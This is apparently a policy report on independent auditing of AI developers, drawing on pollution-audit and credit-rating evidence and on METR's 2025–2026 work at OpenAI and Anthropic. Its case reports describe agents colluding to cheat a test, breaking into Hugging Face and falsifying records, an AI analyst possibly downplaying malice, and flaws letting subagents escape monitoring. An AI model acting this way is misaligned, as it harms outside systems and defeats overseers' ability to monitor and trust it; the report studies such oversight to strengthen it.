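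Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that this evidence could be just as fragile. A probe might give the same result every time without measuring what matters, and one trained on known kinds of deception could miss a new kind. They hope agreement between the three methods would reduce this risk. If a trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

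In May 2026, they thought that enclaves could do such work on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but could not yet do all of it on the largest models. A month later, McCann-Sayles and Verma reported Pour Demain's results with GLM-5.1, which is about ten times the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. But recording internal activity is only part of the proposal. Developers would still have to provide the model as it was before safety training, which they may be reluctant to do.

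## Experiments and market records: when the party being checked pays

A secure enclave could prove which test ran on Heron, but Larkmoor would still choose and pay the people who wrote the test. No known experiment has measured how such payments affect assessors of AI models. The strongest evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then had the pollution measured independently.

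### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants studied by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* each had to hire and pay a private audit firm to visit in three seasons of the year, take pollution readings and report to the plant and the state regulator. According to the paper, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

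The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and void the auditor's reports on other plants.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system, which made four changes:

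- **Assignment:** The researchers randomly chose an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment:** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for an honest audit and a small profit.
- **Repeat checks:** Engineering colleges that never audited these plants measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
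- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
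| Repeat checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, compared with repeat checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would comply without standing out. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

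About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system made the difference look larger, and when the researchers capped readings at the 99th percentile, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

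The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings under 1.5 times the limit.

### Which changes deserve the credit

Every plant under the new system got all four changes, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The trial therefore shows that the changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed.

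In the study by Duflo and colleagues, nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. Pay for accuracy probably helped too. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have changed then. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise check there.

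The changes probably depended on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won them business despite the checks. Random assignment alone would not have helped if the fee was too low to pay for the work.

The trial gives clearer evidence about which safeguards were not enough. The old system already had certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of removal, yet about 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Several proposals for AI auditing rely heavily on the same safeguards.

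Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the choice. Plants now pay a fixed fee. J-PAL does not report whether the audits have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with auditors.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

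Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl writes that if an agency refused to give the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant agency. The ratings turned out to be far too generous.

That alone doesn't prove that payment was to blame, since the agencies could have made honest mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single agency, one close to the business of selling ratings and one that monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have had better information than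 its published ratings reflected.

Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. This pattern is hard to explain if fees had no influence, though it doesn't establish which rating was right in any given case.

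The best-known failure in company auditing is Arthur Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that research on financial audits has found a systematic bias towards the client's management. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued around the time of Enron that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so they may have been less attached to their clients than Andersen was.

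Some evidence suggests that concern for reputation can keep auditors honest even when the party being checked pays them. Andersen's clients left it after Enron, which gives other auditors a strong reason to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues expect this to work best in markets with few auditors, and in a companion study they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they also think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. Andersen's clients left only after the damage was done. According to Scholl, governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left, and the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

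After the reforms that followed Enron, companies still chose and paid their auditors. In 2002, Congress created a body that decides who can audit listed companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. New rules limited the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission called for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so we can't use the record after Enron to judge how well such a reform would work in finance. The Illinois audit law is closer to these reforms than to the Gujarat experiment, since the developer still picks the auditor.

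### Shopping for a lenient assessor

A developer can benefit from choosing its assessor even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that Larkmoor has five to choose from, and that each has an independent 10% chance of approving a bad disclosure by mistake. If Larkmoor has to accept one at random, its chance of approval is 10%. If it can try them one after another and publish only the first approval, the chance is:

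1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 41%

| Assessors the developer can try | Chance that at least one approves a bad disclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Adding assessors makes a bad approval more likely if the developer can hide refusals. Requiring three of five assessors to approve would keep the risk at 0.86%.

Five is a realistic number of verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved verification organizations, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from LawAI, a group that studies AI law. Certification by one of these organizations would help a company in court.

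When assessors share weaknesses, shopping around among them is less effective because a second opinion is more likely to match the first. If half of each assessor's misses had one common cause, Larkmoor's chance would fall from 41% to about 28%, although the three-approval rule would also be weaker.

Trying the assessors one at a time would take Larkmoor about 16 weeks on average if each assessment took 20 business days, AEF-1's usual minimum. It would need an average of 4.1 assessments before it got an approval or ran out of assessors. Larkmoor could save time by hiring several at once, or by asking about their methods first and hiring the one with the easiest tests.

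The calculation also assumes that each mistake happens by chance. If some assessors are always lenient, Larkmoor only has to find one and can then rehire it for every model. Assessors may also notice that leniency brings repeat business, as audit firms in Gujarat probably did.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels, each would contribute roughly $10–50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. This would remove the direct commercial tie between developers and assessors, but they suggest that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum should provide the first money. If contributions stayed voluntary, a large developer that disliked an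 assessor could threaten to leave. Requiring contributions by law would reduce that leverage.

A fund doesn't prevent shopping if developers can still choose which assessor it pays, so someone else has to assign the assessors, as in Gujarat. Assigning new ones every year might be wasteful, because an assessor could need months to learn how an AI company like Larkmoor works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when clients have complicated books. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which Larkmoor could not end early, would let an assessor deliver bad news without losing the contract. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period so that they don't become too close to one company.

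Repeat checks would give assessors a reason to be careful. A second assessor could rerun a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of Heron and compare the results. The second assessor should not depend on Larkmoor for work either, which is why the colleges in Gujarat were a good choice.

Publication rights address the hidden refusals. If Larkmoor had to list every assessor it had hired, readers would see that four had declined to approve Heron before the fifth agreed. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would partly solve this problem by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer could not quietly shelve a bad one. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference,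 with penalties for companies that retaliate.

LawAI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital when they judge how safe a developer is. An insurer that set its prices too low would lose money, whereas a lenient auditor might lose nothing. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has less reason to worry about the worst disasters. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI could cause widespread harm all at once, which is harder to insure than car accidents.

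### Fathom's licensed verifiers and Scholl's objection

The nonprofit Fathom has done most to promote licensed verifiers (IVOs). According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, philanthropists fund the group and it takes no money from corporations. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and one of its advisers, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, give the fullest version of the argument in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They would therefore have the government set the required outcomes and license several verifiers, which would compete to develop good tests. The verifiers would design and run the tests themselves, and could update them much faster than a legislature could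 amend a law.

Developers would still pay the verifiers that check them, and Fathom's best answer to this conflict of interest is the threat of losing the licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the required protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. A verifier that kept quiet to please one client would therefore put its whole business at risk.

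Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government approval too. The punishment for a bad rating came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the legal minimum and compete on speed and price. Pressure from customers may not help. Building buyers want strict fire rules because they could be hurt, but a company buying an AI model may prefer fewer restrictions if most of the harm would fall on others.

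Scholl also argues that the obvious remedy, assigning verifiers to developers at random, would undermine Fathom's plan. It would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but verifiers would no longer have to compete for clients, and this competition is supposed to produce better tests.

Part of the dispute is out of date because Scholl was criticizing a voluntary scheme that offered developers some protection from lawsuits in return for joining. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, and a Fathom author argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional. But Scholl's main objection still applies, because developers would choose their own verifiers under the Act.

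Legal benefits could make developers more tempted to shop for a lenient verifier. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which a court would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. A lenient verifier's approval would then be worth money in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

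Auditors in the Gujarat trial were randomly assigned to clients but competed for bonuses based on accuracy, which suggests that random assignment and competition can coexist. A government could similarly assign AI verifiers at random and give more work to those that found the most planted faults. Verifiers would then try to impress the government instead of the developer. They could still be private firms, as the Gujarat auditors were, so Scholl's evidence is a better argument against letting developers choose their verifiers than against having a market.

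The threat of losing a licence is less convincing without repeat checks, since Gujarat's regulator could already revoke licences under the old system. The FRONTIER Act's standard would also make leniency hard to prove, because it accepts risk mitigation if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, and a lenient one could defend almost any approval. Fathom itself wants the bill to let the government push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

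### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

AI verifiers would probably depend on each client more than the auditors in Gujarat did. In the first year of the trial, 42 firms produced 340 audits, or about eight each. The FRONTIER Act's verification rule would cover only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. If those developers were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and they shared five verifiers, most verifiers would have a single client and could go out of business if they lost it.

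A shortage of assessors would also weaken some of the remedies. If only two or three assessors were free, Larkmoor could often guess who would get the next assignment. Many qualified people have worked for AI companies and, as Koivula and Tlaie note, may still own shares they can't yet sell. A government might hesitate to remove one of five verifiers for the same reason it hesitates to close a large accounting firm.

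The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of verifiers. Developers would not have to hire one until a year after the government had licensed a verifier with room for a client. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would monitor the market's capacity, according to the policy-tracking service PRIA. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, are more optimistic and think that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, along with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the expertise and mainly lack a system that requires and rewards their work.

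How well the Gujarat evidence applies depends on what the assessor is checking. Pollution is measured in numbers, and a second team can repeat the measurement. The same is true of some claims in a system card, such as the share of dangerous requests that Heron refused. A judgment that Heron's safeguards are adequate is more like a credit rating, because it may take years and a rare event to prove it wrong. The evidence from finance is more relevant to such judgments, and it is less encouraging.

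The effect is probably not the same size for AI assessors. Many auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than it would have cost to take the readings, and there is no evidence that AI assessors do this. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, but caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

More honest audits might also do little to change developers' behaviour if the penalties are small. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mainly those facing closure. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $1 million, the same as Illinois's for a first violation, but the Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

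## Case reports: outside assessors at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

METR has done much of the outside checking at leading AI companies. It accepts access to models and free use of them but no other compensation, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it avoids one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. The companies still decide whether to invite METR, what it can examine and sometimes what it can publish. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 shows how those decisions limit an assessor.

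### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, to analyse the agents' actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were already helping to check what had happened in the two companies' networks, as OpenAI (July 2026) said in a public update.

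Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, but after they found gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. The IT company noze points out in *The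 METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* that no outsider has independently investigated the events of 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's testing infrastructure.

Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and let them talk with staff. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used the board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

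The investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and could not question the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, although the cases the investigators saw were small and easy to spot.

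There was also too much text for the three investigators to read themselves. Each would have had to read about 72 long transcripts a day for all six days. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. They wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied or given a misleading picture in some of its analysis.

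The investigators gave one example of how this could go wrong. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not clearly say that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst was deliberately misleading, but the second review made the error worse, as one would expect if the two shared a weakness.

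On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, an auditor that uses the audited system's own AI model gets 0 for shared components, and therefore 0 overall. That seems too harsh here, because most of the activity came from a different model and people checked some of the analysis. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least part of the reading. It's unclear whether OpenAI would have allowed one.

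### Was it independent?

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report except the agreed description of its scope and terms. According to beSpacific's reprint of the report's opening (2026), METR states there that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check what OpenAI removed, so they have to rely on this statement.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of the AI analysis, which would have been about $400,000 at its normal prices. This is better described as a research expense than as income, since the investigators could spend it only on the investigation.

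In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and METR's access to future incidents would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted powers closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another commenter objected that the team was too small and could answer only a fixed list of seven questions. A third replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return when their first set of data proved inadequate.

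The critics are right about the terms, but the terms don't affect every finding equally. The finding that 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack is fairly credible because OpenAI had little to gain from it. The report's omissions call for more caution. It contains no verdict on OpenAI's safeguards because OpenAI did not ask for one, and a reader who saw only the words "independent investigation" might not realize this.

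The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident, which came out on the same day. They had not seen it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, so where the two accounts agree, they may not be independent sources.

Developers had given METR quite different publication rights earlier in the year, as the table shows. The Frontier Risk Report was METR's study of how four companies use AI internally, based partly on information the companies had not published.

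| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (May) | No right of approval, but the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release (June) | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident (August) | OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, except the description of scope and terms |

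The June evaluation gave OpenAI the most control. METR (June 2026) disclosed this in a note on independence and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Without the note, a reader could not tell an approved text from one that METR had published freely.

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

An assessor can also start from what a developer has published. Anthropic first tried this with METR in 2025, on a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see the material withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

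Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR (March 2026) published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. This avoided confusion about which version each verdict applied to, a problem that has come up throughout the document studies. METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence in the first version clearly.

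METR was much more critical of another report that Anthropic published that February. METR (May 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the conclusion of its section on the risk that AI would take over and speed up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

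METR was therefore willing to publish an unfavourable verdict on a company whose cooperation it needs. Such a verdict is better evidence that an assessor is frank than a policy on conflicts of interest, though one verdict doesn't prove that the assessor is always frank.

The review still left much of the evidence unchecked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished material, including the survey, internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this through other projects. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the public report. The review shows that the argument was weak, but not whether the survey results were accurate.

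OpenAI has commissioned a narrower kind of review. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it asked METR to comment on how it had tested them for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "methodology review", according to METR (October 2025). OpenAI then published a list of the recommendations it had followed, with reasons, so readers could see what the review had changed. A methodology review can find mistakes in a developer's reasoning without examining its starting assumptions. METR was not asked, for example, whether the models would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

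### An assessor inside Anthropic

All these reviews relied on material that the developer had selected. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the developer's offices. They can test live systems, interview staff and ask for documents as new questions arise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a leading AI developer.

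One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found a bug that left "subagents", which an agent starts to do part of its work, completely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Another flaw could cause the system to mislabel an agent's activity and so fail to monitor it. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Basic tricks also easily fooled the monitors, even when METR warned the monitors about the attack.

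An outsider probably could not have found the first two problems by reading a risk report or testing a finished model, because both depended on how Anthropic had connected its systems. But the pilot covered only part of the monitoring, and METR's published account does not mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. Anthropic's systems also change constantly, so the findings may not have stayed accurate for long.

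### The pledges of autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or a security risk, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

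Anthropic's pledge is more specific because it includes a continuing arrangement and limits the company's right to redact. But both pledges are public statements by chief executives, and neither company is known to have published a contract for a permanent team. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how long the evaluators would stay, who could dismiss them, or what would happen if the company refused a request.

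Some work has continued. METR lists an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both companies already knew METR, and neither project involves a standing team with published terms. The White House accord gives its signers until 31 December to hire an external auditor, which might lead to firmer contracts.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

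OpenAI has also dismissed three employees, two of whom linked their dismissal to contact with assessors. OpenAI denied the link. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the company's internal records.

The dispute matters because embedded assessors need staff to speak openly. Charnock and colleagues expect interviews to reveal unwritten practices, and sometimes concerns that staff have not raised with their managers. They also cite earlier research on why employees withhold or alter what they tell reviewers. The reasons include pressure from the organization and legal worries. If OpenAI's staff believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor, they will probably say less, whether or not they are right.

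Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. The developer's employees who answer the evaluators' questions would need similar protection. For example, an assessment contract could let staff speak to evaluators without a manager present, and require the developer to tell the evaluators if it later dismisses anyone they interviewed.

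### How many people can do this

Few organizations are capable of this work. By September 2026, only METR and Redwood Research had carried out embedded assessments at a leading developer. Apollo Research, SecureBio, the government institutes and others had tested models mostly from outside. Regulators in many countries use resident inspectors in other industries, and the United States keeps at least two at each nuclear plant. Placing two at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take twelve qualified people working full time, four times as many as investigated the Hugging Face incident.

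Money may be less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which received funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is more than Koivula and Tlaie would ask any one developer to pay into their proposed common fund each year, and it makes METR less dependent on any single company. But money can't quickly produce people who understand a developer's systems as well as its senior researchers do. Evaluators who move inside a company also have less time to test models before release.

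Assessors and developers also have close ties. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with such a history would be impractical and undesirable because so few people have the expertise. They would rely instead on disclosure and on waiting periods before an evaluator could join the developer or a competitor. American law already requires some senior bank examiners to wait one year before working for a bank they supervised.

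Assessors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR lists 15 model evaluations on its website, 12 of which it did in partnership with a developer. The other three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights were already public. METR could have tested those without permission, but it could not have done the same with an unreleased OpenAI model. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could stop inviting it to evaluate models.

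### Three designs

Researchers have proposed three main ways to make this checking more regular. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers having an independent party assess whether a developer is following its own framework, with versions from minimal to comprehensive. Brundage and colleagues use their four assurance levels to state how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock and colleagues focus on getting assessors inside the company, especially to examine risks from AI that developers use internally.

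These proposals can be combined. For example, an embedded team could carry out a compliance review and state which assurance level it had reached. The proposals also share several authors, so their agreement on a point is weaker support than agreement among three unrelated groups would be.

Assessors would find different problems at Larkmoor under each design. A compliance reviewer would check whether Larkmoor had arranged the outside test of Heron that it promised in its March framework. An auditor working at Brundage and colleagues' second level would also rerun some of the tests. An embedded assessor might learn in September that someone planned to change "will" to "may", and could ask why before Heron's release.

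### Access

Brundage and colleagues describe their first level as the peak of current practice. They recommend it for all leading developers, and the second level for those closest to the state of the art. The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of good outside access today. METR could query the finished model and a version without its usual guardrails, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR answers to a questionnaire about its internal practices, but METR did not test those practices itself.

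Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to have the same access as staff who do similar work. The developer would grant requests by default and would have to explain any refusal to the assessor. At a minimum, the assessors would examine how well the developer monitors its agents, whether those agents can exceed their permissions, and whether models remain aligned during and after training. Checking during training could be important because a model can show signs of deception partway through that are no longer visible in the finished version.

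Developers worry that outside assessors will overhear trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than sending login details over the internet, since the developer can supply the laptops, log what assessors do and check what they take out. Anthropic's models recently broke into outside systems during tests run in other organizations' environments, which gives this argument some support. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

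The industry's own documents require less access. Methodology reviews, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as a form of third-party assessment, need only the developer's description of its methods and results. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible", while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies use the phrase "as appropriate". A developer could comply with any of these without allowing an assessor on site.

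### Independence

Charnock and colleagues would let assessors receive money from a developer as long as it did not depend on the findings or create a significant commercial tie. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has set similar minimum conditions. Brundage and colleagues go further on supervision by proposing a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer could not look for an assessor willing to accept worse ones.

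Unlike assessors on a six-day visit, a permanent team that eats lunch with Larkmoor's engineers for two years may come to see the company's difficulties from the company's side. Rotating the assessors would help, but there may be nobody to replace them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' colleagues who aren't based at the company periodically review the team's findings. This takes few resources and seems worth doing from the start.

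The comparison with nuclear plants and banks is less reassuring on this point than on access. Resident inspectors in those industries work for the government and the company can't remove them, whereas an embedded assessor is at Anthropic or OpenAI because the chief executive agreed to it.

### Publication

Assessors could publish nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive details, but the assessor would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it would follow and why it rejected the others.

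Brundage and colleagues focus more on how readers interpret the result. They want each report to state its assurance level and the assumptions behind its findings, and they want a finding to expire automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. Under this rule, METR's March findings about Anthropic's monitoring would have expired when Anthropic changed the system in a way that made an assumption false. The developer or an embedded assessor would have to tell readers when that happened.

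Some developers might accept an assessor only if they could block the report's publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would allow this, but the public would still learn the dates and purpose of the assessment. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company publish good reports and withhold bad ones, which resembles shopping for a lenient auditor. Readers could reasonably treat a blocked report as a bad sign, although a company might have another reason for blocking it.

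Another objection is legal, since an assessor's findings could become evidence against the developer. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside security consultant's report. A developer that invites assessors might therefore expose itself to lawsuits that a more secretive competitor would avoid. This is a good argument for making assessments compulsory, since every developer would then face the same risk.

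### Escalation

METR has not described any formal procedure in its pilot at Anthropic for dealing with a serious problem that the company refused to fix. The pilot didn't need one, because Anthropic acted quickly on at least the most urgent findings. A company under more commercial pressure, or facing a more expensive repair, might not act as quickly.

Charnock and colleagues propose that the assessor first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person did not resolve a serious concern, it would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving boards and executives the full, unredacted audit report and, in some cases, sharing it with regulators.

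Reporting to a government is the most contentious step. Charnock and colleagues want it for particularly serious problems that the board has failed to address, but they expect it to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because developers may refuse to host someone who could report them. Under their starting proposal, assessors therefore escalate problems no further than the board. If an embedded assessor found that Heron's safeguards did not work and Larkmoor's board decided to release Heron anyway, the assessor could say so in its next quarterly report, which might appear up to three months after the release.
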